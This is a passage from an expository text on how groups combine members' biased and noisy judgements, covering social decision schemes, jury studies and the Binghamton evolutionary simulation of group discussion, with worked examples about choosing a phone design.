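| 0 : 5 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All splits | 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

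The same staff with the same bias choose the wrong phone 60, 68, 53 or 8 percent of the time, depending on the scheme.

Majority schemes and similar ones, such as two-thirds schemes, have the most evidence behind them. Researchers have found them in juries, in choices between bets, and in discussions of attitudes. Groups typically follow them when nobody can prove an answer right, so members treat the number of supporters as evidence. Researchers have found equiprobability in only a few unusual tasks. Kerr and colleagues know of no task in which groups followed a strictly proportional scheme, but they use it as a baseline because it reproduces individual choices exactly.

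"Truth wins" describes groups solving problems such as simple mathematics. Laughlin and Ellis hypothesised, and Kerr and colleagues adopt the hypothesis, that it needs four conditions. Members must agree on what would count as a correct answer, have enough information to find it, and recognise it when someone proposes it. Whoever has the answer must also have the ability, willingness and time to explain it.

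Under these conditions, the option that members accept as correct wins. Galileo's inquisitors agreed that everything revolved around the earth, so his observations of Jupiter's moons did not persuade them. If the phone team is convinced that a modern phone must be thin, one advocate of the thin phone might be enough to win over the rest. The team would then choose the thin phone whenever at least one of its five members favored it at the start, which would happen 99 percent of the time.

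### How majority rule enlarges a lean

Under majority rule, a group is more likely to choose a popular option than a single member is, because larger samples have more stable majorities. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A thousand tosses of that coin almost always give more heads than tails. In the phone example, three-person groups choose the thin phone 65 percent of the time, five-person groups 68 percent and eleven-person groups 75 percent. If only 40 percent of staff had favoured it, five-person groups would have chosen it 32 percent of the time. Majority rule therefore makes groups more likely than individuals to make an error that most individuals make, and less likely to make one that most avoid.

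The effect of individual noise therefore depends on the shared bias. Suppose the thick phone is actually better by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each member's judgement of the difference contains a private, normally distributed error. One team has no shared error, while in the other the survey makes everybody overrate the thin phone by 0.2, so it seems 0.1 better than the thick one.

| Shared error | Standard deviation of private error | One member votes correctly | Majority of five is correct |
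|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 84% | 97% |
| None | 0.4 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.2 towards the thin phone | 0.1 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.2 towards the thin phone | 0.4 | 40% | 32% |

Private noise makes the vote worse when members don't share an error, but better when they do, because more members pick the right phone by accident. Even so, the noisy biased team is right only about one time in three. Removing the shared error would raise that to about two times in three.

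### Measuring bias changes the answer

In thought experiments, Kerr and colleagues applied each type of scheme to every possible level of individual bias, mostly for groups of eleven. Whether groups were more biased than individuals depended on the scheme and on how one defines the bias.

The first definition compares choices with an ideal. Suppose people choose between a certain loss and a gamble with the same expected loss. By a simple standard of rational choice, they should be indifferent, so about half should take the gamble. If 60 percent do, majority rule in a group of five increases the bias from 10 percentage points to 18. For this ideal, majority rule enlarges every individual bias unless all individuals already make the same choice. Equiprobability always shrinks the bias because it pulls groups towards an even split.

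Majority rule can also match an ideal by coincidence. If 75 percent of people ought to choose the gamble and only 60 percent do, about 75 percent of groups of eleven will choose it under majority rule. But majority rule would have raised the figure just as much if the ideal had been 60 percent.

A second definition of bias compares people who have received information they ought to ignore with people who have not. If jurors who read hostile newspaper stories before a trial convict more often than jurors who did not, the difference measures the bias. Kerr and colleagues compare a trial with balanced evidence, where the stories raise the proportion of jurors favouring conviction from 45 to 55 percent, with a trial where the evidence is weak and the proportion rises from 5 to 15 percent. The bias is 10 points in both trials. In juries of five under majority rule, it grows to almost 19 points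 in the first trial (conviction rates rise from 41 to 59 percent) and shrinks to 2.5 points in the second (0.1 to 2.7 percent). When nearly everyone already agrees, the majority outvotes the few jurors whom the stories swayed.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same group. Kerr and colleagues imagine a group of habitual gamblers. When a researcher describes the outcomes of a gamble as losses, 95 percent of them take it, and when the researcher describes the same outcomes as gains, 85 percent do. In groups of five under majority rule, the figures become 99.9 and 97.3 percent. The groups are more biased than the individuals if bias means distance from indifference (50 percent), but less biased if it means the effect of the wording, which shrinks from 10 points to 2.6.

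The third kind of bias is ignoring information that people should use. If individuals make the same choices with or without the information, and groups combine their members' opinions by the same scheme in both cases, then groups will ignore it too. Yet Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which individuals ignored how many other people had behaved in the same way as the person they were judging, while groups took it into account. Discussion must therefore have worked differently in groups with different information.

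### Evidence from real groups

Kerr and colleagues found fewer than thirty studies that compared individuals and groups on the same bias. The studies covered fifteen biases, seven of which had been examined by only one study each. Findings that groups were more biased than individuals somewhat outnumbered findings that they were less biased, but no pattern dominated. Because each group makes only one decision, a study has far fewer group decisions than individual ones, so an equally large effect may be statistically significant among individuals but not among groups.

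The best evidence for amplification comes from mock juries. MacCoun (1990) varied the attractiveness of a defendant in trials with four-person juries. Making the defendant unattractive raised the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and 18 among juries, as expected under a majority scheme.

Kaplan and Miller (1978) found that discussion reduced a shared bias instead of amplifying it. In their re-enactment of an attempted manslaughter trial, jurors judged the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan argued that jurors know they should ignore a lawyer's manners, so they mostly discuss the evidence, which then outweighs their private prejudices. Kerr and colleagues point out that majority rule would give the same result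 even if discussion did not correct those prejudices. Kaplan and Miller had made the evidence either strong or weak, so most jurors already agreed, and majority rule shrinks this kind of bias in lopsided cases.

If discussion corrects prejudice, it should do so even in close cases, whereas majority rule should make prejudice worse in those cases. Most of the jury studies in Kerr and colleagues' review found more bias in juries than in individual jurors, and the exceptions came roughly where majority rule predicts them. This favours the majority-rule explanation, though few of the studies directly measured how juries combined their members' preferences into a verdict.

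Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) measured how group discussion affects the conjunction error, in which people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. They tested people individually and then put them into groups of four. When two members had made the error, the group made it 69 percent of the time. When only one had, the group made it 58 percent of the time. Over all 567 group discussions, their figures imply an error rate of about 66 percent for individuals and 73 percent for groups. The wrong answer evidently seemed more convincing in discussion than the right one. Where individual error rates were low, however, groups made the error less often than individuals did.

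Biasing information can also change the scheme itself. McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) gave three-person groups a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the researchers described the outcomes as gains, a single member who preferred the certain option prevailed over two who preferred the gamble in five of six groups. When they described the outcomes as losses, a single member who preferred the gamble prevailed in six of eight. The description changed how many members started on one side and also made that side's arguments more persuasive. The pattern disappeared when groups communicated by computer, perhaps because the winning argument was harder to make that way. There were few groups, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

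*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports more recent and much larger experiments on three biases that make people favour aggressive foreign policies, including the tendency to take more risks to avoid losses. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether the members decided as equals or advised a leader who made the decision. A proportional scheme would give this result for groups of equals, but the experiments measured the size of the bias and did not test which scheme the groups used.

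In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For groups of equals, they used the median answer as the group's decision, which is equivalent to majority rule when there are two options. For the other groups, they used the leader's answer. The biasing information affected agents and people in the same direction in five of six comparisons. The risk-taking bias appeared under both decision rules. The team compared agents with people under each rule but did not test whether the rule changed the size of the bias, so the results do not show whether majority rule amplifies it.

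Kerr and colleagues also conclude that teaching members how to use information can do more than asking them to discuss it longer, because groups under majority rule use information in the way most of their members think proper. If three of the five people on the phone team understand that a survey of office workers cannot represent the whole country, majority rule will favour setting the survey aside.

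## How the discussion simulation works

The phone team starts with no numbers to average and no list of the 1,024 possible designs to vote on. One member proposes a design, another changes the screen, a third merges two proposals, and the team may choose a phone that nobody had in mind before the meeting. A social decision scheme doesn't cover options that members invent while they talk, because it only predicts which of their first opinions will prevail.

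According to Dionne and colleagues, earlier computer models of group decisions had a similar gap. Models with a social network typically let people choose only between two options or pick a number between 0 and 1, while models with more complicated problems left out the network. The models also commonly assumed that each person always has one decision in mind, but real people often have several half-formed ideas at once and may still be undecided after the group has made its choice.

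The Binghamton model therefore tracks ideas instead of people, using a structure borrowed from biological evolution. The ideas under discussion form a population. Each complete idea corresponds to a genome, and each yes-or-no choice within it corresponds to a gene. The group's members are the environment that determines which ideas multiply and which die out. Sayama and Dionne call this a drastic simplification, because real members also have interests, motives and strategies that affect the outcome.

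Dene Farrell, Sayama, Dionne, Yammarino and David Sloan Wilson presented the earliest version of the model at a 2007 conference on complex systems in Boston. Farrell's master's thesis, *Modeling collective dynamics of social systems* (2012), reprints it as a chapter. A different Farrell wrote the reply to the Zürich study of estimates. Sayama and Dionne's 2015 paper uses essentially the same model, and the 2019 paper by Dionne and colleagues rebuilds it.

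### Giving every idea a value

An idea is a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each of its M choices (ten in the phone case). The program must assign a true value to each of the 2ᴹ possible ideas.

It starts by drawing ten ideas at random as reference points. One of them gets the value 1, another gets 0, and the other eight get random values in between. The program then fills in the remaining values by interpolation. An idea's value is a weighted average of the ten reference values, and near references count more than distant ones. The distance D between two ideas is the number of choices on which they differ, and the weight is 1/D². For an idea v and reference ideas v₁ to v₁₀,

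U(v) = Σ U(vᵢ)/D(vᵢ, v)² ÷ Σ 1/D(vᵢ, v)²

Both sums run over the ten references.

Three choices and two references are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the only questions are whether the phone should have a long-life battery, a radio and a torch. The phone with all three, 111, is worth 1, and the phone with none, 000, is worth 0. Idea 110 differs from 111 on one choice and from 000 on two, so the weights are 1 and 1/4, and its value is

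(1 × 1 + ¼ × 0) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.8

Idea 100 differs from 111 in two choices and from 000 in one, so the weights swap and its value is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. By symmetry, any phone with two of the features is worth 0.8 and any phone with one is worth 0.2.

A feature's value therefore depends on the rest of the design, so members cannot decide on each feature separately. Adding a battery to a phone with none of the features raises its value by 0.2, then adding a radio raises it by 0.6, and finally adding a torch raises it by 0.2.

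A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers in it. The best of the 1,024 ideas is therefore the reference idea worth 1, and the worst is the reference worth 0. To get a rough picture of the rest, suppose that the other nine references are all five choices away from the idea in question and that the eight random ones average 0.5:

| Choices away from the best idea | Number of such ideas | Approximate value |
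|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.50 |

The value rises steeply close to the best idea and is nearly flat elsewhere, at about 0.5. Only 56 of the 1,024 ideas differ from the best one in at most two choices. In an actual run the references are scattered, which creates smaller peaks too. The highest of eight random values between 0 and 1 averages 8/9, so a typical problem has a runner-up worth nearly 0.9. A group that settles on the runner-up still gets a high score.

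The model depends on similar ideas tending to have similar values. If values were random, a group that found a good design would learn nothing about similar designs, and deliberate discussion could do no better than trial and error. Management researchers often use another kind of artificial problem, the N-K landscape, devised by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Dionne and colleagues preferred interpolation because it makes shared bias easier to introduce.

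### Where the two errors enter

The interpolated values make up the true utility function. To add shared bias, the program distorts the ten reference ideas and interpolates again, which produces the master function. Individual noise then makes each member's function differ from the master function. If β and ν are both zero, all the functions are identical.

Even a group with no error still has to find the good ideas, because members can score any idea that comes up but cannot scan all 1,024 and name the best. Similarly, people can often tell whether they like a phone's design when they see it but could not have described it beforehand.

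The program fixes each member's utility function before the discussion starts, and the discussion doesn't change it. If the engineer overrates cameras at the beginning, she overrates them just as much at the end. Members affect one another only by changing which ideas are under discussion and how many copies of each there are. In the 2011 simulation of shared mental models, another chapter of Farrell's thesis, members instead revised their own views during the discussion.

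### What members can do

All the ideas under discussion form a pool, which can contain several copies of the same idea. The number of copies stands for the idea's popularity. Each member makes one move per round. To find an idea worth supporting or attacking, a member draws five ideas at random from the pool and ranks them by its own utility function. The 2007 and 2015 versions have six moves, which the papers name after biological processes:

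- Advocacy (replication): the member adds another copy of the best of its five ideas.
- Criticism (subtractive selection): the member deletes one copy of the worst of the five.
- Random change (random point mutation): the member copies the best of the five, flips each of its ten answers with probability 0.2, and adds the result whether or not it is any good. This corresponds to asking "what if?" in a meeting.
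- Improvement (intelligent point mutation): the member makes five randomly changed copies in the same way, compares them privately, and adds only the one it scores highest.
- Combination (recombination): the member takes the best of its five ideas and another drawn at random, and at each of the ten choices swaps their answers with probability 0.4. This produces two new ideas, and the member adds the better one.
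- Random invention (random generation): the member adds a completely random idea, without consulting its utility function or the pool. This corresponds to a sudden inspiration.

Drawing five ideas makes members selective, but they overlook any idea they don't draw. In a large pool, the best of five random ideas comes from the better half 31 times out of 32. However, if a pool of 100 contains a single copy of an excellent idea, that idea turns up in a draw of five only 5 percent of the time, while an idea that makes up a fifth of the pool turns up about two-thirds of the time. Popular ideas therefore have more chances to win support, and an excellent new idea can go unnoticed.

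Random change flips two of the ten answers on average, and in about one case in nine it flips none, which makes it the same as advocacy. If an idea is one answer away from the best design, a changed copy matches that design only if that answer flips and the other nine don't, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.027. Improvement makes five changed copies, so its probability of finding the best design is 0.13, provided that the member recognises it. Improvement is good at climbing towards the nearest peak, but Farrell and colleagues expected it to do poorly when there are many peaks, where random changes can help a group escape from a lesser one.

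Combining two parent ideas changes only the choices on which they differ. If both include the radio, so do both offspring. The more the parents differ, the further the offspring can be from either of them.

Criticism is the only move that shrinks the pool. It removes one copy of an idea, so a single member cannot eliminate an idea that others have backed several times. Dionne and colleagues connect this rule with shared leadership, in which no one person has that power. The model also has no boss or expert, and everyone gets the same number of turns. They compare the format to meeting techniques in which everyone contributes in turn.

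Sayama and Dionne present these moves as examples and emphasize the framework, to which other researchers could add their own moves.

### One round by hand

The three-choice phone problem is again the example. Five members share one pool, with no bias and no noise, so everyone scores 111 at 1, designs with two features at 0.8, designs with one at 0.2, and 000 at 0. The pool starts with 000, 100, 010 and 001.

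| Member | Move | What happens | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improvement | Makes five changed copies of 100 and adds the best, 110 | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110 |
| 2 | Advocacy | Adds a copy of 110 | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 110 |
| 3 | Criticism | Deletes 000 | 100, 010, 001, 110, 110 |
| 4 | Combination | Swaps the last answers of 001 and 110, which gives 000 and 111, and adds 111 | 100, 010, 001, 110, 110, 111 |
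| 5 | Random change | Copies 110, but no answer flips | 100, 010, 001, 110, 110, 110, 111 |

The fifth member would have worked on 111 if it had drawn it, but it drew the other five ideas. After one round, the most popular design is 110, with three of the seven copies, and the best design has only one.

In another round, any member who drew 111 while looking for something to advocate would add a copy, because it beats everything else. It would probably soon overtake 110. But if the discussion stopped here, the group would have chosen the second-best kind of phone even though the best was already under discussion.

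### Measuring quality and agreement

When the last round ends, the program counts the copies of each idea. The idea with the most copies is the group's decision, even if it lacks a majority, so decision quality in this example is 0.8. Members don't hold a final vote in which they could compare the leading ideas.

To measure convergence, the program first calculates the entropy of the pool, a quantity from information theory that is larger when support is more spread out. If pᵢ is the share of the pool that idea i holds,

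H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The sum runs over all the different ideas in the pool. If only one idea is left, H is 0. If two ideas each have half the copies, H is 1, because an outsider would need one more yes-or-no answer to know which is the final choice. If all 1,024 ideas have equal support, H is 10, which means all ten choices are still open.

Sayama and Dionne read M − H as the number of choices on which the group has effectively made up its mind. Dividing by M puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

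convergence = (M − H)/M

With ten choices, two ideas with equal support give (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9, and four give 0.8.

M − H only approximates the number of settled choices, because entropy doesn't measure how similar the ideas are. If the two remaining phones differ only in the torch, the group has settled nine of the ten choices, and the score is 0.9. The score is also 0.9 if the phones differ in everything, although the group has then settled none.

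Convergence also depends on the size of the pool. In the three-choice example, the four starting ideas give H = 2 and a convergence of (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33. After the round, H is about 2.13 and convergence falls to 0.29, even though 110 has a clear lead. The members have added more ideas than they removed, and three of the other ideas still have one copy each.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the full model. With the 2007 settings, six members make 60 moves each, 360 in total. Members choose with equal probability among six types of move, five of which add an idea and one of which deletes an idea. The pool therefore grows from four ideas to about 244 on average. Four different ideas have a convergence of 0.8 before anyone has made a move, while 244 different ideas would have 0.21. A low final score is informative in comparison with other groups that made the same number and mix of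 moves, as in Sayama and Dionne's comparisons of different levels of bias and noise, but it doesn't by itself mean that the members quarrelled.

### From one shared pool to separate memories

In the 2007 and 2015 versions, all members read from and write to the same pool, and they act in the same order every round. In the 2019 version, each member has its own memory, which starts with five random ideas, and is linked to other members. *Effects of Social Network Size and Topology on Evolutionary Decision Making* (2015), a conference summary of the newer model, states that the results of a member's moves go into its own memory and to the members it is linked to. The order of turns changes randomly each round.

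Dionne and colleagues also separated judging ideas more clearly from inventing them. Only advocacy and criticism still use the draw of five. In their 2013 preprint, which describes each move in detail, members randomly pick which ideas to change or combine, and a combination adds both new ideas instead of only the better one. The new model no longer includes random invention. Groups that relied on it in the older model had generally performed badly.

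| | Shared pool (2007 and 2015) | Separate memories (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per idea (M) | 10 | 10 |
| Reference ideas | Set of random ideas | 10 |
| Members (N) | 6 in the 2007 paper | 5, fully connected |
| Starting ideas | 4 for the whole group in the 2007 paper | 5 for each member |
| Rounds | 60 in the 2007 paper | 60 |
| Order of turns | Fixed | Random in each round |
| Moves | Six, equally likely | Five |
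| Advocacy and criticism | One-third of all moves | Half of all moves |
| Range of β and ν | 0 to 1.2, in steps of 0.2 | 0 to 1 |

Each of the five members of the 2019 group is linked to the other four, so every new idea reaches all five memories at once, and a criticism deletes a copy from each. The memories differ mainly in the ideas that members started with, and the group behaves much as if it had a single whiteboard. Separate memories matter more in larger networks. Dionne and colleagues ran the model with up to 640 members but kept the average number of links at four, which they considered a typical number of people one can have a meaningful conversation with at once. In the larger networks, most members therefore never hear from one another directly.

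The number of starting ideas makes a bigger difference to a small group. A random idea has a 5.5 percent chance of lying within two choices of the best one, by the counts in the table of values. The chance that at least one idea is that close is about 20 percent for the four ideas of a 2007 group and about 75 percent for the 25 ideas of a 2019 group.

In the runs that varied bias and noise, members of the group in the 2019 simulation were equally likely to judge an idea or invent one. In other runs, Dionne and colleagues varied this balance and got the best decisions when 70 to 90 percent of the moves were advocacy or criticism. A group that only advocated and criticized would never consider an idea that wasn't there at the start.

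Dionne and colleagues ran the 2019 model 500 times for each combination of β and ν and averaged the results. Each run has its own random landscape of values, so each is a different problem. A single run is not very informative, because a group can start next to the best idea or get stuck on the second-best one. But the average is fairly precise, because quality lies between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.5, and the standard error of an average over 500 runs is at most 0.5/√500, or about 0.02. Dionne and colleagues also tried several other parameter values and found no substantial difference in the results. Sayama, Dionne and Yammarino later worked with Cao, Dong and colleagues to study how people, rather than simulated members, generate ideas together, in *Effects of Network Connectivity and Functional Diversity Distribution on Human Collective Ideation* (2023).

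## Shared bias in the simulation: agreement without quality

In the Binghamton program's models, the group's picture of the problem contains a shared error before discussion starts, and nothing the members do can change it. Sayama and Dionne varied the size of this error, β, in the model with one shared pool of ideas, and Dionne and colleagues varied it in the model with separate memories. In both, biased groups agreed as firmly as unbiased ones, but on worse ideas.

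### How the program distorts the group's picture

The program distorts the ten reference ideas in three steps:

1. It flips each of the ten answers in each reference idea with probability 0.25β.
2. It adds a random amount between −β and β to the value of each reference idea.
3. It rescales the ten new values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

It then recalculates all the other values from the distorted references, which gives the master utility function.

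Flipping an answer attaches a value to the wrong design. If a phone with a keypad and a long-life battery is worth 0.9, one flip can transfer that 0.9 to a phone with a keypad and a small battery. Adding a random amount makes the group overrate or underrate a design. Rescaling then returns the values to the range from 0 to 1. If the random amounts have left values running from −0.2 to 1.3, the program adds 0.2 to each and divides by 1.5, so a value of 0.7 becomes 0.6. Every group, however biased, therefore rates one design as perfect, at 1, and another as worthless, at 0.

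At β = 0.4, each answer flips with probability 0.1. A reference idea keeps all ten answers with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and on average one answer flips. The random amounts can also change which reference idea the group likes best. If the two best are worth 1 and 0.9, the runner-up overtakes the best 38 percent of the time, assuming that every amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is equally likely. The same assumption gives the following chances for a typical problem:

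| β | An answer flips | A reference idea keeps all ten answers | The best reference idea still ranks first | The group's favourite is truly the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 60% | 64% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 35% | 47% | 16% |
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 30% | 2% |

The group's favourite is the best idea only if the best reference keeps both its answers and its rank, so the last column is the product of the two before it. A group that misses the best idea does not always lose much value, because designs that differ from it in a single answer are worth about 0.85. But at β = 1 the worst reference idea outranks the best in one case out of eight, which cannot happen when β is below 0.5.

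### How a group passes over the best phone

The three-choice phone problem shows what a small distortion does to a discussion. Suppose that the last answer of the best reference, 111, flips, so that everyone in the group believes the ideal phone has a battery and a radio but no torch (110). The weighted average now gives different values:

| Design | True value | Value in the group's picture |
|---|---|---|
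| 111 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 110 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 101 and 011 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 and 010 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 001 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example round, the fourth member combined two ideas to produce 000 and 111, and added 111 to the pool. That member would do the same here, because the group still rates 111 at 0.9. But anyone who later draws 111 and 110 together will now advocate 110, even though 111 is the best phone.

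Once 110 has enough copies, the discussion ends with everyone supporting that design and rating it at 1, although its true value is 0.8. The members cannot notice the 0.2 difference because they all rate the phone with the torch slightly lower than 110.

### Quality falls to the level of random ideas

Without bias or noise, the six-member groups in the 2007 version of the model, which Farrell reprints, found ideas with a true value close to 1. Quality fell as β rose. In the five-member groups that Dionne and colleagues simulated, quality was only about 0.5 when β was near 1, so 300 moves of discussion produced ideas no better than random ones.

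Random ideas score about 0.5 because most of the 1,024 ideas do. In a group with β = 1, the best reference idea ranks first only 30 percent of the time. Even then, two or three of its ten answers have usually flipped, and ideas that far from the best score roughly 0.6.

Quality stops falling at about 0.5 because this kind of bias scrambles the group's information without consistently favouring bad options. If a rival firm had instead planted a survey that reversed every value, so that the group rated each idea at 1 minus its true value, the group would settle on the worst phone, with a true value of 0. A real shared error that consistently favours bad options can therefore do more damage than any β in the simulations.

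### Why the group agrees just as firmly

Convergence stayed about the same while quality fell. The 2007 paper describes convergence as "largely unaffected" by β, and Dionne and colleagues found no effect. Quality can fall without affecting convergence because the program builds each member's utility function from the master function, and members use only their own functions to choose what to support, criticise or change. The program looks up the true utility only once, after the last round, to score the group's decision.

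If two groups have the same master function and the same sequence of random draws, their discussions will be identical and will converge in the same way, even if the function is correct for one group and badly distorted for the other. Only the final score will differ. Sayama and Dionne write in their description of the model that bias "only affects the true utility value of the final group decision".

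Their comparisons, however, average over many different problems, so the landscapes that biased groups face must also be as easy to agree on as those that unbiased groups face, and they very nearly are. Flipping some answers in a random string of ones and zeros produces another random string, and rescaling restores the range from 0 to 1. The only change is that adding random amounts bunches the eight values in between slightly closer to the middle.

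The convergence result thus follows from how Sayama and Dionne designed the model, and a large effect of β would have been a sign of a programming error. The result is not evidence that real groups with a shared error agree as easily as other groups. It applies to a real group only if its members also get no information about the true value of their ideas until they have decided. A team that chooses a phone in one meeting, without prototypes or trial sales, comes close to meeting this condition.

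Outside information would break the link between bias and undisturbed agreement. If the program let one member test a phone on customers halfway through, that member's values would change, and a biased group would start to disagree more than an unbiased one. In the thermometer experiment, where everyone could see a correct reading in every round, few participants agreed with their peers on a wrong value, even when several people received the same error.

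Feedback does not always correct a shared picture, though, because a group also has to interpret it. *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, a theoretical working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, assumes that people who exchange interpretations adopt the one that best explains the data, given what they already believed. In many kinds of network, this exchange leaves their beliefs closer to where they started than the data alone would have. Suppose the thin phone sells poorly in its first month. If someone on the team blames a bad season for the launch, that explanation fits both the sales figures and the team's belief in thin phones, so the others may accept it and leave the design alone.

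### Whether better discussion habits help

Even if nobody can correct the group's shared view, the group might search more skilfully for good ideas. Dionne and colleagues tested this by varying p, the share of moves in which members judge ideas (advocacy and criticism) rather than invent them (random change, improvement and combination). They kept the group at five members who all heard one another, fixed individual noise at ν = 0.2, and repeated the runs at different levels of bias.

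Convergence rose with p because advocacy adds copies of popular ideas and criticism removes weak ones, whereas each invention adds a new idea with little support. Quality was best at p = 0.7 to 0.9. At p = 0.8, the five members spend 240 of their 300 moves judging ideas and 60 inventing them. At p = 0, they invent ideas without advocating or criticizing any, so the idea with the most copies at the end may lead by chance.

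Bias lowered quality in these runs too. A group that searches well finds the idea that looks best in its own picture of the problem, so the idea's quality depends on how accurate that picture is. At β = 0.4, even a group that could compare all 1,024 ideas would pick the truly best one only about 16 percent of the time. Searching well still helps at moderate bias, because the distorted picture partly resembles the true one, but it can't make up for the distortion.

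Sayama and Dionne had earlier compared a balanced group, whose members used all six moves equally often, with seven lopsided ones, in which one or two kinds of move made up 95 or 96 percent of all moves. These runs had no individual noise, and the balanced group made the best decisions. Groups that almost exclusively advocated and criticised agreed most firmly but chose poor ideas, while those that mainly combined ideas, or combined and improved them, chose better ideas but agreed less. The 2007 paper also reports these comparisons with bias, which had much the same effect in the lopsided groups as in the balanced one.

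The evidence from people is weaker. In one experiment, Sayama and Dionne asked 45 students in 12 groups to write a catch phrase for a mediocre laptop. They told four groups to be critical throughout and four to be creative, and gave the other four no special instruction. A separate class of more than 120 students then rated the phrases. The creative groups produced significantly more ideas than the groups with no special instruction, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

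In another experiment, 40 students in groups of three or four used touch screens to design moving patterns of simulated particles. The researchers recorded every change to a design over 36 usable sessions. Creative groups again produced the most ideas, and the ratings again did not differ significantly. In both experiments, the groups without instructions produced fewer ideas than the creative groups but received comparable ratings. Sayama and Dionne conclude that people are naturally balanced and that telling them to be critical or creative upsets the balance. That is possible, but the catch-phrase experiment had only four groups in each condition, so it could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

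A third experiment, with 21 students, gave a clearer result. Groups whose software let them both mix and mutate patterns made designs that the class rated significantly higher than those of groups with neither tool. But none of these experiments gave the groups a shared misconception, so they test only how well people search and not whether searching well can overcome bias.

### Where a shared error comes from

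In the phone case, the shared error came from a survey that the whole team had read. The program similarly assigns β from outside, before anyone has spoken. Members of a real group may also form a common picture as they talk. *The effects of mental model formation on group decision making* (2011) simulates this process. Its simulated members revise their views during the discussion, unlike those in the models that include β.

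In the version described in Farrell's thesis, the problem is a hilly landscape of values, usually with two continuous choices, such as a phone's price and its screen size. Each member starts with rough values for 20 points on the landscape and estimates the rest by the same distance-weighted average as in the models with β. In each round, one member proposes a change to the group's plan and the others vote. Members accept a proposal that looks better than their own position, and sometimes one that looks worse but is close to their position. In a group of three, the proposer can change the plan alone during the first third of the discussion, needs one other vote in the second third, and needs both in the last.

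The main variable was memory, the number of remarks each member remembers from each colleague. A remark contains a proposed plan and the value the speaker expects it to have. A listener who remembers a remark treats it like one of its own 20 points.

Without memory, members generally stayed apart. In one run the plan kept oscillating and ended up in a place none of the three knew anything about. When members remembered only one remark per colleague, groups of three often settled quickly on a single region, while a group of six split into two camps. Members who remembered 40 remarks came to see the area under discussion in nearly the same way. Elsewhere their views hardly changed, and in some places they grew further apart. Averaged over the whole landscape, two members' values for the same plan still differed by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much they remembered.

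Memory made the groups agree faster but did not make their plans better. According to the thesis, groups without memory explored more but could not agree on one of the plans they found, while groups with memory agreed before they had explored enough, and these two weaknesses offset each other. In problems with eight choices, groups never settled on a single plan, though memory still brought members closer to agreement.

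Learning of this kind can turn one member's private error into a shared one. If the sales manager wrongly believes that a certain large screen is worth 0.9 and says so, the other members will store that value as though they had observed it. The next time they discuss large screens, nobody will object. But members who store one another's remarks also average errors that differ, which should make their pictures more accurate. The simulation measured how alike the members' pictures became, not how far they were from the truth, so it doesn't show which effect was stronger. Similarly, the Zürich students who saw one another's estimates moved closer together while their group's error hardly changed.

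Dionne and Sayama, with Chanyu Hao and Benjamin James Bush, also modelled how leadership affects this process. In *The role of leadership in shared mental model convergence and team performance* (2010), simulated members repeatedly share opinions, respond to one another's, and then revise their understanding of the team. Under participative leadership, everyone communicates with everyone. Under leader-member exchange, the leader has an inner circle whose members all communicate with one another, while outsiders communicate only with the leader.

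Participative teams generally came to see things more alike than teams with an inner circle. But their performance improved only when members had different areas of expertise and also took a strong interest in one another. In all other conditions, performance fell most in participative teams and least in teams with an inner circle. This may be because outsiders who hear only from the leader keep more of their own views, so a poor shared view spreads less completely.

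A later model, in *Leading teams over time through space* (Lungeanu, DeChurch and Contractor, 2022), compares leadership structures using data from four real crews of four people. Each crew spent 45 days in a NASA habitat in Houston that imitates a space mission. Almost every day, crew members rated how closely eight parts of their work, such as maintenance and staying on schedule, were related to each other. The researchers used these ratings to measure how similarly any two members saw their tasks. The average was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

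They then simulated crews with eight patterns of leadership. Views became most similar when all four members relied on one another for leadership, followed by crews in which everyone relied on one person. This agrees with what the 2010 model found about convergence, but it cannot confirm what that model found about performance. The study of Singapore's combat teams also compared soldiers' views with those of experienced captains, whereas Lungeanu and colleagues compared crew members only with one another, so a crew whose members all misunderstood their work in the same way would have received a perfect score.

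## Individual noise in the simulation: less agreement and less quality

As private errors grow with ν, the group's support ends up spread over more ideas, and the leading idea is worth less. A shared error doesn't disturb the simulated discussion, because every member misjudges the ideas in the same way. The drop in quality may be surprising, because averaging shrinks private errors, and so does majority voting in a group without bias.

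### How each member gets a private picture

The program first builds the master utility function, U. Then, separately for each member, it goes through all 1,024 ideas and replaces each value with a random one from the interval

[max(U − ν, 0), min(U + ν, 1)]

The maximum and minimum keep every value between 0 and 1. If ν is 0.2 and the master function values a phone at 0.9, a member may value it at anything from 0.7 to 1, rather than up to 1.1.

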